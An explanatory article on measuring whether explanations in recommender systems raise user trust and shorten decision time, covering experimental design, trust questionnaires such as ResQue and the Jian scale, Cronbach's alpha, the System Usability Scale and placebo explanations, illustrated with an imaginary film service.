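# Measuring whether explanations in recommender systems improve trust and decision time

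## What explanations are meant to do and how the claims are tested

A recommender system is software that guides each user towards items likely to suit them, out of a set too large to search by hand. Shops, streaming services and news sites use such systems. Many show a short explanation beside each item, such as "because you watched X", that tells the user why the system recommended it or helps them judge it. Designers often claim that explanations make users trust the system more, decide faster or find the interface more usable. These are claims about cause and effect, so testing them requires clear definitions and careful comparisons.

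An imaginary film service shows each subscriber twenty films on its home screen, each with a one-sentence reason for recommending it. One program ranks the films and another writes the reasons. Most films are included in the subscription, but a few new ones cost extra to rent.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Recommender Systems* (2023), Hulstijn, Tchappi and colleagues separate explanations that give grounds for a particular recommendation from explanations of how the system works. The film service's sentences give grounds for one title at a time, but these need not be the grounds the ranking software actually used. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), Tintarev and Masthoff note that to explain can also mean to describe clearly. "It is a funny comedy" may help a viewer choose, even if the film came up only because people with similar ratings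 liked it. So two studies of "explanations" may have tested different things, one a true account of the algorithm and the other a short description of the film.

### Seven aims, and how they conflict

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that an explanation can serve. The sentences in the right-hand column are invented for the film service.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
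| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "People who rate films as you do gave this one high marks." |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "Suggested because you like horror. Wrong? Change it here." |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "You finished eight of the last ten films we suggested." |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Slow and nearly wordless, with a bleak ending." |
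| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "Everyone is watching this tonight." |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Comedy, 88 minutes, fine for children." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | "One for a rainy Sunday, with an actor you love." |

If a recommender displays "Everyone is watching this tonight" under a dull thriller, more people will probably play it, and more of them will regret it. The explanation is a success if measured only by plays. Detecting the harm to effectiveness requires asking viewers afterwards what they thought of the film, which is why Tintarev and Masthoff compared ratings from before and after viewing in their own experiments.

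Detailed explanations can also slow users down. A sentence that covers the director, the cast, the tone and the ending may help a viewer judge a film, but if it takes three seconds longer to read, a viewer who reads twenty of them spends an extra minute. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, found mostly negative effects on efficiency when they compared explanations with none, and attributed this to the extra information users had to process. Tintarev and Masthoff note that transparency can also lower a user's trust, if the user sees how the system works and thinks little of it.

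Researchers have to state the aim of an evaluation before they pick a measure, but many have not. Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies of explanations in recommender systems and other advice-giving software, which they found through a search in August 2016. Of these, 190 proposed a technique or a tool. Most of these 190 did not state their purpose outright, and in 21 the reviewers found no sentence that indicated one. Only 40 of the 190 evaluated the proposal beyond a toy example.

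Nunes and Jannach also argue that trust is rarely the provider's ultimate goal. A film company, for example, wants subscribers to stay and hopes that trust will keep them. Evidence that explanations increase trust doesn't show that trust leads subscribers to renew, and vice versa.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Measuring trust requires a more precise definition than "confidence in the system". Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. On the film service, the subscriber's goal is a good evening. The outcome is uncertain because she has not seen the film, and she could lose two hours and perhaps a rental fee.

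Lee and See developed their theory of trust for situations with heavier losses than a poor choice of film. One of their cases is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. It is unclear how much of the theory applies to choosing a film. A subscriber with almost nothing at stake may not have an attitude that counts as trust, but will still answer a questionnaire about it.

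One account treats trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs and feeds an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a subscriber believes that the last few suggestions were good, comes to trust the service, and intends to watch tonight's top pick, but falls asleep before starting it. She still trusts the service, but the log contains no evidence of that trust.

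Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects the two definitions with a simple model in which people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. Under this model, a subscriber might accept a free film but refuse an expensive rental without any change in attitude. The statements "I trust this service" and "I would rent a film on its advice" therefore measure different things, even if both are listed under trust.

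Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever is trusted, in this case the system. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes this distinction as common ground between philosophy and psychology. Hulstijn and colleagues adopt Mayer's three components of trustworthiness: ability, benevolence and integrity. For the film service, ability would mean picking films that subscribers go on to like, benevolence would mean not pushing whatever earns the company most, and integrity would mean keeping to consistent principles, such as giving honest reasons.

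Adding an explanatory sentence under each title does not change the quality of the ranking. A rise in trust is therefore an improvement if subscribers had underrated the service, but it worsens their error if they already overrated it. Lee and See call the match between trust and true capability "calibration", and a trust score alone cannot show whether calibration got better or worse.

Reliance is the behaviour of following a recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) give reasons to distinguish it from trust. People sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, and a person whose choice matches the system's may simply have had the same preference. For example, a subscriber who had already planned to watch a film has not relied on the recommender when she finds that film at the top of her screen.

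More reliance is not always better. Users can over-rely on a recommender by accepting bad recommendations or under-rely on it by rejecting good ones, and appropriate reliance avoids both. *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?* (Tintarev, 2023) gives an example of over-reliance from decision tasks in which people were right 94% of the time when the system was right and wrong 75% of the time when it was wrong. These percentages can only be calculated for tasks with a correct answer. Choosing a film to suit someone's taste has no correct answer, so the nearest substitute is whether the viewer liked the film after watching it.

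### Usability and decision time

Usability is, roughly, how easily and satisfactorily people can do their task with an interface. The international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines it more strictly as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users reach specified goals in specified circumstances. Usability is therefore an outcome of use, and one cannot determine it from a screen design alone. The same home screen may work well for someone browsing on a television and badly for a parent looking for a cartoon on a phone.

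The ISO standard defines effectiveness and efficiency differently from Tintarev and Masthoff. In the standard, effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goal, whatever it is, and efficiency covers effort and money as well as time. When a study reports better "efficiency", the term may therefore refer to time alone or to something broader.

Decision time is the time from a stated starting event to the user's choice, so it depends on which event is chosen. Suppose a subscriber opens the home screen, scrolls for 40 seconds until a certain film appears, and presses play 15 seconds later. Her decision time is 55 seconds if counted from when she opened the screen and 15 seconds if counted from when the film appeared. An explanation under that film's title could plausibly change the 15 seconds. It can hardly have changed the 40 seconds before she saw it, though explanations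 under the other titles might have. *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*, a study of tag-cloud explanations, describes one direct measure of efficiency as the difference in the time users need for the same task with and without an explanation.

Software can log time and clicks, but trust is a construct, which researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers to several questions. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein similarly write in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* (2025) that logs can capture reliance and efficiency, while trust and satisfaction often need a questionnaire. Hulstijn and colleagues want both kinds of data because each can help explain the other. If a minority of users dislikes a system, the logs may show that their sessions ran longer, and reading those sessions may reveal a misunderstanding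 that designers can fix.

### Comparing people who see explanations with people who do not

Suppose subscribers can turn on explanations in a settings menu, and those who do report more trust than those who don't. The explanations may have raised their trust, but it is just as possible that people who already like the service are more likely to explore its menus.

To test an explanation, a computer randomly assigns each subscriber either to a group that sees it or to a control arm that does not, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The estimated effect is the average outcome among subscribers assigned to see the explanation minus the average in the control arm.

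In a between-subjects design each person sees one version, while in a within-subjects design each person sees all of them and researchers compare people with themselves. The within-subjects comparison cancels out stable differences between people, such as reading speed, so a smaller sample is often enough. But seeing one version can affect how people respond to the next. For example, a subscriber who saw explanations on Monday may miss them on Tuesday if they are gone. Researchers vary the order to spread such effects evenly, but this does not remove them.

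Nunes and Jannach tabulated the sample sizes of 45 user studies. The 20 between-subjects studies had a median of 98 participants, and the 21 within-subjects studies had a median of 40. The other four tested a single version, with no comparison. They also found that only ten studies simply compared explanations with no explanations. Most compared several kinds of explanation or interface, sometimes including a no-explanation condition. Without that condition, an experiment can show that one explanation works better than another, but not whether either works better than no explanation.

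### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

Studies also differ in how close they come to real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels.

At the application-grounded level, real users do the real task, as when doctors use a system's explanations while diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help people with the same task. For the film service, such an explanation might be a sentence from a good critic.

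Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people but simplifies the task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or read one and predict the system's output. These studies cost less and can recruit from a larger pool of participants. They suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a stand-in for explanation quality, such as how few features a model uses, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model, though it may also be useful when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

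A field experiment or public pilot on the live film service is application-grounded. A laboratory experiment in which paid participants choose from a mock-up list and never watch the film is human-grounded. Either level can use questionnaires, choice records and timers, because the level depends on who does which task, not on the instrument. A computed score, such as the share of films for which the software can produce a reason, is functionally-grounded. It cannot by itself support a claim about trust or decision time, because both are facts about people. A realistic setting is not enough to establish cause, because without a control arm even logs from a million real subscribers leave open why they behaved as they did.

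Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels of evaluation to inform one another, with simplified tasks modelled on real ones and computed scores checked against real performance. This connection is weak in recommender research. Wardatzky and colleagues read 1,012 papers for a survey and observed that papers proposing new explanation methods mainly evaluate the algorithm's output, while user-centred papers often show participants simulated recommendations and explanations. Researchers rarely follow one method from the algorithm to the user, so good results from the two kinds of paper may concern different explanations.

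### The causal question

The claim that explanations build trust and speed up choice is too vague to test unless it specifies the users, the comparison display, the outcome and the period. For the film service, one testable question is whether showing a one-sentence reason under each title, compared with the same screen without it, shortens the time from a title's appearance to pressing play among subscribers in their first month, measured over four weeks.

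Who the users are matters because people react differently to the same explanation, and an average can hide a group that it puts off. Tintarev and Masthoff describe an earlier film study by Herlocker and colleagues in which an explanation naming a favourite actor or actress was strongly persuasive on the whole, but how well people accepted it varied widely.

The effect a study measures depends on what the explanation is compared with. If the comparison display leaves the explanation's space blank, a difference in trust or decision time could come from the content of the reason, the extra text on the screen, or both. Comparing the explanation with a placebo, which looks like a reason but gives none, would separate the two effects.

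Hulstijn and colleagues, again following Mayer, describe trust as a loop in which each outcome changes how trustworthy the other party seems the next time. An experiment that stops after one evening would miss these later changes. For example, an explanation that persuades subscribers to watch a dull thriller may raise both plays and trust scores that evening but lower trust by the end of the month, once they have watched a few such films.

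## How questionnaires measure trust and usability

Subscribers to a film service would interpret the question "Do you trust our recommendations?" in different ways. One might think about how good the films are, another about what the company does with her viewing history. Researchers usually ask several questions about the same construct, such as trust, and combine the answers, so that the result depends less on how people interpret any one question.

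### From answers to a score

Researchers call each statement in a questionnaire an item. People answer on a response scale, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Suppose the film service uses three items:

- "I can depend on this service's suggestions."
- "This service has my interests at heart."
- "I am wary of this service's suggestions."

A subscriber rates three trust items from 1 to 5 and answers 4, 5 and 2. The last item is reverse-worded, so agreeing with it indicates less trust. Researchers therefore subtract her answer from 6, which turns the 2 into a 4. Her trust score is the average of 4, 5 and 4, which is 4.33.

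Reverse-worded items reduce the bias from people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 4 to all three items scores 3.33 here, but would score 4 if all three were favourable. But hurried readers may overlook the change in wording and answer the wrong way round.

Averaging gives every item equal weight and treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and either assumption may be wrong. A score of 4.33 also means little by itself, because nobody knows how much trust it represents. It becomes useful when researchers compare it with the average from a control group that answered the same items.

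### Cronbach's alpha

Averaging makes sense only if the items measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different items go together. For *k* items:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals that sum and alpha is 0.

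If three items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, their total has a variance of 6, and Cronbach's alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Ten such items would give an alpha of 0.91. A long questionnaire can therefore reach a high alpha even if its items are no more strongly correlated than those of a short one.

A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust. The film service could ask whether its films are "good", "enjoyable" and "worth watching", and call the average a trust score. Alpha would probably be high, because people who like the films would agree with all three, but the score would measure how much they like the films.

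### Trusting beliefs and intentions

McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar's *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* (2002) divides trust in online sellers into four broad constructs, which contain 16 narrower ones. Disposition to trust is a person's general readiness to trust others, and institution-based trust concerns the setting, such as whether shopping online feels safe. Trusting beliefs are beliefs about a particular seller, and trusting intentions are a willingness to depend on that seller. An explanation under a film title could plausibly change a subscriber's beliefs about the service, but probably not her general readiness to trust people.

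In *Trust and TAM for Online Recommendation Agents*, Wang and Benbasat (2004) applied the idea of trusting beliefs to a recommender. They asked 120 students to choose digital cameras with the help of a program and then rate it on a scale from 1 to 9. They called the program a "virtual advisor" because people in a pilot test found that term easier to understand than "recommendation agent".

| Construct | Sample item | Number of items | Alpha |
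| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | "This virtual advisor has good knowledge about digital cameras." | 5 | 0.85 |
| Benevolence | "This virtual advisor puts my interest first." | 3 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | "This virtual advisor provides unbiased product recommendations." | 3 | 0.75 |
| Intention to adopt | "I am willing to let this virtual advisor assist me ..." | 3 | 0.89 |

The overall trust score depends on how the three beliefs are combined. Suppose someone gives 8 to every competence item and 5 to every benevolence and integrity item. The average of all 11 answers is 6.4, because competence has the most items, while the average of the three construct scores is 6.0. Reporting the three scores separately avoids this problem and preserves the differences between them. Competence and integrity correlated at only 0.34 in the camera study, so many students must have rated the advisor quite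 differently on the two.

Some trust questionnaires ask whether a recommender is benevolent. Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, concluded from a laboratory experiment that consumers do perceive such human characteristics in recommenders. On a commercial service, though, the question may be ambiguous. A subscriber who disagrees that the film service "puts my interest first" may be thinking of a recent price rise, and an explanation under a film title is unlikely to change her answer.

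### ResQue and the wider user experience

ResQue, short for "Recommender systems' Quality of user experience", covers much more than trust. Pu, Chen and Hu, in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems* (2011), tried 43 questions on 239 people and kept 32, which measure 15 constructs on a scale from 1 to 5. The constructs form four layers:

- perceived qualities of the system, such as "The items recommended to me matched my interests"
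- beliefs, such as "I easily found the recommended items"
- attitudes, such as "Overall, I am satisfied with the recommender"
- intentions, such as "I will use this recommender again"

The questionnaire treats trust as an attitude and measures it with four statements in a construct called "confidence and trust", which has an alpha of 0.763. One statement is "The recommender can be trusted". The other three cover whether users are convinced of the recommended items, expect to like them, and feel more confident about their choice. A better ranking algorithm would probably raise scores on all four, so a high score may reflect good recommendations more than good explanations.

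One item specifically covers explanations: "The recommender explains why the products are recommended to me". A separate item measures transparency: "I understood why the items were recommended to me". A subscriber who sees a reason but doesn't understand it could agree with the first and disagree with the second.

Pu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of how the constructs influence one another. In this model, explanation affects trust only through transparency. In units of standard deviations, the link from explanation to transparency is 0.22 and the link from transparency to trust is 0.14, so the indirect effect of explanation on trust is only about 0.03 (0.22 × 0.14). The link from perceived usefulness to trust is 0.69. But participants rated websites they had chosen themselves, without random assignment, so the figures cannot establish how an explanation would affect trust.

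The minimum for acceptable reliability can differ between papers. ResQue's two items for perceived ease of use have an alpha of 0.535, which is above the minimum of 0.5 that Pu and colleagues set but below the 0.70 that Wang and Benbasat used.

For a quicker survey, Pu and colleagues suggest asking one question per construct, 15 in all. RecSysWiki's *Simplifying user-centric evaluation* likewise describes replacing five to seven items per concept with the one or two most accurate. Short surveys annoy people less, but a researcher who asks only one trust question has to choose it carefully. For example, "The recommender can be trusted" and "I am confident I will like the items recommended to me" belong to the same ResQue construct, but a subscriber who suspects a streaming service of promoting its own films may still expect to enjoy them.

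### From system to behaviour

A fixed questionnaire leaves open why an explanation worked or failed. Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems*, set out a chain of causes that researchers can follow in an experiment:

1. An objective aspect of the system changes. The film service adds a reason under each title.
2. Users perceive the change. Subscribers notice the reasons and find them clear.
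3. Their experience changes. They judge the service more useful, find choosing easier or are happier with the film they picked.
4. Their behaviour changes. They scroll less before pressing play.

Questionnaires measure users' perceptions and experiences, while logs record their behaviour. Suppose the film service adds reasons to its recommendations and finds no change in experience. A more prominent display might help if subscribers did not notice the reasons, but it probably won't if they understood them and did not care. Knijnenburg and colleagues make the same distinction between perceiving a feature and finding it personally relevant.

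The chain also helps to interpret logs. In their own studies, less browsing was associated with a better opinion of the system, although a company might have taken the drop as a loss of interest.

Their framework includes personal and situational characteristics alongside the chain, among them the trust users bring with them. In ResQue, trust is an attitude that results from using the system. A researcher can measure both, for example by asking about disposition to trust beforehand and trust in the recommender afterwards, but should not treat the two scores as interchangeable.

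Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest ResQue as a starting point but do not prescribe particular questions, because the right ones depend on the system's purpose. RecSysWiki's *Standardization of user-centric evaluation* describes their framework as a guide for experiments that compare systems, not as a way to score the user experience of a single recommender.

### The System Usability Scale

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, produces a single score, and researchers can use it for almost any kind of system. Respondents rate ten items from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered items are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex".

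To calculate the score, researchers subtract 1 from the answer to each odd-numbered item and subtract the answer to each even-numbered item from 5, so each item contributes 0 to 4 points. They then add up the points and multiply the total by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100.

Suppose a subscriber answers 4 on every odd item and 2 on every even item. Each item contributes 3 points, so her total is 30 and her score is 75. Another subscriber answers 4 on every item. His odd items contribute 3 points each and his even items only 1, so his total is 20 and his score is 50. Anyone who gives the same answer to all ten items scores 50. The score is not a percentage, so 75 does not mean that three quarters of the system is usable.

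SUS measures how usable people find a system, not how quickly or accurately they complete a task. Its items are about the whole system, so one extra sentence under a film title may barely affect the score, even if it helps people choose. SUS is better suited to detecting a larger side effect, such as a cluttered home screen.

A score without a comparison also gives little information about any one feature. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 studies of recommenders that users talk to, including a nutrition adviser with an average SUS score of 84.7. That score is high, but readers cannot tell from it how much the system's explanations contributed, if at all.

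### How studies word and combine trust questions

Researchers often mix standard items with their own. Mahmud and colleagues counted 71 different measures of user experience in those 23 studies, only six of which measured trust. Some studies used ResQue, while others used questionnaires written by their own researchers. *CRS-Que* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has since adapted ResQue for conversational recommenders. Two papers that report higher "trust" may have used quite different questions to measure it.

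*Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2021) used a questionnaire that combined items from several sources. The 170 participants saw a list of 30 hotels with explanations drawn from guests' reviews. Some participants could explore the explanations in more detail than others. They all then answered the questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

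The trust scale in this hotel study combined beliefs, such as whether the system is honest, with intentions, such as willingness to share information with it. A participant who believed the system was honest but preferred to keep her details private could get the same middling score as one who doubted its honesty but had no worries about privacy. The scale's high alpha (0.90) suggests that such people were uncommon in this sample, but the two attitudes are still distinct.

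Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler measured the system's perceived effectiveness on a separate scale, with an alpha of 0.85. For explanation quality, they averaged five items (alpha 0.82) on whether the explanations were clear, convincing, satisfying and sufficient, and whether they made participants confident of liking the hotel. The group with more detailed explanations gave higher average ratings for trust (4.05 versus 3.86), effectiveness (4.11 versus 3.91) and explanation quality (4.17 versus 3.92). Because all three differed by similar amounts, it is unclear from the questionnaire whether the extra detail had three separate effects or only improved people's general impression.

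In *How to Recommend?*, Berkovsky, Taib and Conway (2017) showed 102 people three film recommenders side by side and asked them to answer each of six questions by picking one recommender, rather than by using a rating scale. In one part of the study, the recommenders listed the same films but gave different explanations. One cited awards, star actors or box-office figures, another listed similar films the participant had liked, and the third gave the film's average score on the film website IMDb. The table shows how the choices divided for four of the questions.

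| Question | Awards and stars | Similar films you liked | IMDb score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which knows most about films? | 54.4% | 13.8% | 31.9% |
| Whose reasons do you understand best? | 29.2% | 37.2% | 33.6% |
| Which would you use for your next film? | 30.5% | 35.9% | 33.6% |
| Which is the most trustworthy overall? | 33.2% | 28.2% | 38.6% |

Only the lead in the top row was statistically significant. Still, a researcher who measured trust by knowledge would have recommended citing awards, though the answers about overall trustworthiness gave little support for that recommendation.

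The remaining two questions, on integrity and benevolence, are harder to interpret. The paper's list of questions defines integrity as giving honest and unbiased suggestions and benevolence as reflecting the user's interests, but its discussion of the results swaps these definitions, so it is unclear whether participants found the IMDb scores or the personalised reasons more honest.

Berkovsky and colleagues then told participants what each recommender was based on and asked again. The share who found the IMDb explanation most trustworthy overall rose from 39% to 48%. Picking a favourite is easy for participants, but it only produces a ranking. The top choice may just be the least bad, since every recommender in this comparison came with an explanation.

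### Ratings that rise and fall together

Researchers who ask only about trust may be measuring something broader. Balog and Radlinski (2020) tested this in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, using all seven aims that Tintarev and Masthoff list. Crowd workers read descriptions of other people's tastes, picked films for them and wrote explanations, each meant to serve one aim. The people who had described their tastes then rated the explanations on a four-point scale.

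Balog and Radlinski used a favourable statement and a reverse-worded one for each aim. For trust, the statements were that the explanation "helps me to trust the recommendation" and that it "does not seem credible". This pair had an alpha of 0.74. Before calculating alpha, they removed people who repeatedly gave inconsistent answers to such pairs. Without this step the alphas were about 0.07 lower, as expected, since alpha measures consistency.

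All seven ratings were at least moderately correlated. Trust, persuasiveness, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency rose and fell together, while transparency and scrutability were more distinct. When people judged one explanation at a time, those written to increase trust averaged 2.76 for trust. Explanations written to help people make a good decision averaged 3.25, and a plain synopsis from a search engine averaged 3.24. Each average came from fewer than 30 ratings, and most such differences disappeared when people judged three explanations at once.

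People also rated explanations more highly when they had liked the film or wanted to watch it. Whether they had already seen it affected their ratings too, and Balog and Radlinski recommend leaving out films that people have seen.

An explanation that raises trust ratings may simply have made a better general impression. Asking about satisfaction and transparency as well helps to distinguish a gain in trust from a general liking for the explanation. The claim about trust is stronger if trust rises much more than satisfaction. If both rise equally, researchers have evidence that people liked the explanation, but little that it affected trust in particular. Correlations between these ratings do not prove that they measure the same thing, since an explanation could still change one without changing the others.

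Balog and Radlinski suggest that satisfaction, transparency and scrutability together may give the most complete picture of an explanation's quality. Measuring only these three is a sensible way to shorten a general survey, but a researcher testing a claim about trust still needs to include questions about trust.

The aims may also have looked more alike than they are because participants judged the explanations without going on to watch the films. When asked whether an explanation helped them predict how much they would like a film, they could have mistaken a merely persuasive explanation for a helpful one.

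### Trust in the explanation, the film or the service

Trust questions also differ in what they ask people to judge. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes between finding an explanation trustworthy and trusting the system more because of it. People can trust an explanation and trust the system less as a result. If the film service suggests a cartoon "because you watched one with your nephew last year", a subscriber may fully believe the reason and think less of the service for using it.

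| What people judge | Example | Can a control arm without explanations answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation | "Did you find the explanations trustworthy for search results?" (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| The recommended items | "I am convinced of the items recommended to me." (ResQue) | Yes |
| The system | "The recommender can be trusted." (ResQue) | Yes |

Subscribers who have seen no explanations cannot rate them, so questions about explanations are useful mainly for comparing different explanations. To find out whether explanations raise trust, researchers need questions that subscribers can answer whether or not they have seen explanations.

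Balog and Radlinski's trust item, that an explanation "helps me to trust the recommendation", also requires participants to judge the explanation's effect on their own trust, and they may not know how much they would have trusted the same recommendation without it. Their efficiency item, about whether an explanation helps people decide faster, has the same problem. If the text was pleasant to read, a person may feel that she chose quickly, even if reading it took extra time.

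RecSysWiki's *Subjective evaluation measures* warns against double-barrelled questions, which ask about two things at once, but even established scales contain them. One of Wang and Benbasat's competence items is about whether the advisor considers both the user's needs and all the important attributes of cameras. A respondent who thinks it does only one of these has no good answer.

### When to ask

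Before people use a recommender, they can report their general readiness to trust and their expectations, but not their experience of it. McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury (2004) found in *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* that people's trust in a web business had different sources before and after they explored its site. Afterward, the site's perceived quality became the main influence, and their disposition to trust and advertising about the company's reputation mattered less. A trust score from before use may therefore mostly reflect what people have heard.

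Asking questions after each recommendation captures reactions while they are fresh and lets researchers link each answer to a particular explanation. But the questions interrupt people and may make them read the next explanation more carefully. They also become tiresome, so Balog and Radlinski limited how many explanations each person rated.

People can judge a system as a whole at the end of a session if they have used it enough. In Wang and Benbasat's pilot test, many participants were unsure how to rate the advisor after choosing one camera. The researchers therefore had everyone make two choices before the questionnaire, and found that opinions had become fairly stable by then.

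An end-of-session score mostly reflects what participants expect of the item they chose. In the hotel study, participants chose a hotel for an imaginary holiday, and the whole task took them about 11 minutes. They could say whether the system seemed honest, but they never stayed at the hotel, so they couldn't report problems such as a noisy room.

The film service could ask subscribers again after a month, when they have watched some of the films it suggested. They would have more to base their trust on, but they may no longer remember any particular explanation. To reduce this problem, Pu and colleagues asked participants to write down a recommendation they had received and then answer the questions.

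A later survey also misses people who have left. If misleading explanations drive the most disappointed subscribers to cancel, those who remain may report higher trust than the control group, even though the explanations did harm. The service should compare how many people in each group cancelled and how many answered the survey before it interprets the difference in trust.

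## Whether self-reported trust scores are valid

A trust score is valid if it measures trust and not something else. A high Cronbach's alpha cannot establish this, so researchers need other tests.

If the film service's trust questionnaire is valid, its items should group together as its designers claim. Scores should be higher for a recommender that picks well than for one that picks badly. Subscribers with higher scores should follow recommendations somewhat more often, because trust is supposed to be one cause of reliance. Scores should not change for reasons unrelated to trust, such as subscribers guessing what the researchers hope to find.

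Passing one of these tests is weak evidence by itself that the scores measure trust, since people would also give higher scores to a better recommender if asked how much they liked the films.

### Trust and distrust on the Jian scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire about trust in automated systems. Seven of its items express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. People answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, and concluded that all 12 items measure a single quality.

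The Jian scale has since become the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI, although it was not designed for AI. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether it works for AI. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan and predictions before collecting data.

Their 1,485 participants each watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system performed well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the Jian scale after each video, with "AI" in place of "system".

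The researchers then compared two statistical models of the answers. In the one-factor model, a single underlying quality accounts for the correlations among all 12 items. In the two-factor model, trust accounts for answers to the favourable items and distrust for answers to the unfavourable ones, and the two factors can be correlated.

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
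| RMSEA (misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (typical gap between actual and predicted correlations) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement over a model with unrelated items) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model met two but missed the RMSEA target by a wide margin, so it fits better but is not fully satisfactory. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but much weaker than the near-perfect negative correlation in the original study.

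Suppose a subscriber answers 5 to all 12 items. Her trust and distrust scores are both 5. To combine them, a researcher reverses her answers to the five distrust items, so each 5 becomes a 3. The combined score is then (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12 = 4.17, close to the middle of the scale.

A new subscriber with no strong views might rate six of the favourable items 3 and the seventh 2, and all five unfavourable items 2. His combined score is (20 + 5 × 6) / 12, which is also 4.17. The first subscriber may trust the service's taste in comedies but suspect it of promoting its own films, while the second barely knows the service. An explanation might affect them differently, but the combined score doesn't show this difference. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against calculating it.

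However, the wording of the items may explain part of the split. The trust items are all worded favourably and the distrust items unfavourably. If some participants overlook the negative wording, a second factor can appear even if trust and distrust are opposites. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which has affected questionnaires about usability and website design.

One argument for measuring trust and distrust separately is that theory supports the distinction and the two have different links with emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. But people who give high ratings to everything would produce a similar pattern, since their answers strengthen positive correlations and weaken negative ones. These results therefore don't settle whether trust and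 distrust are separate attitudes. Reporting two scores is still safer, because readers can combine them later but can't recover them from a single average.

The scale clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones. Average trust was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one, while distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. The results for the cars were similar. These were extreme contrasts, though, and participants only watched the systems on video. The experiment does not show whether the scale can detect the much smaller effect of a one-sentence explanation under a film title.

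### Explanations that explain nothing

A trust score should not rise just because there is more text on the screen. This concern goes back to a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher wanted to copy only a few pages, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

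*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared real and placebo explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

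Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. The median answer to this question was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebos and 5 with real explanations, so real content may have raised reported trust more than placebos did. But the placebo and real groups had the same medians on the other trust questions.

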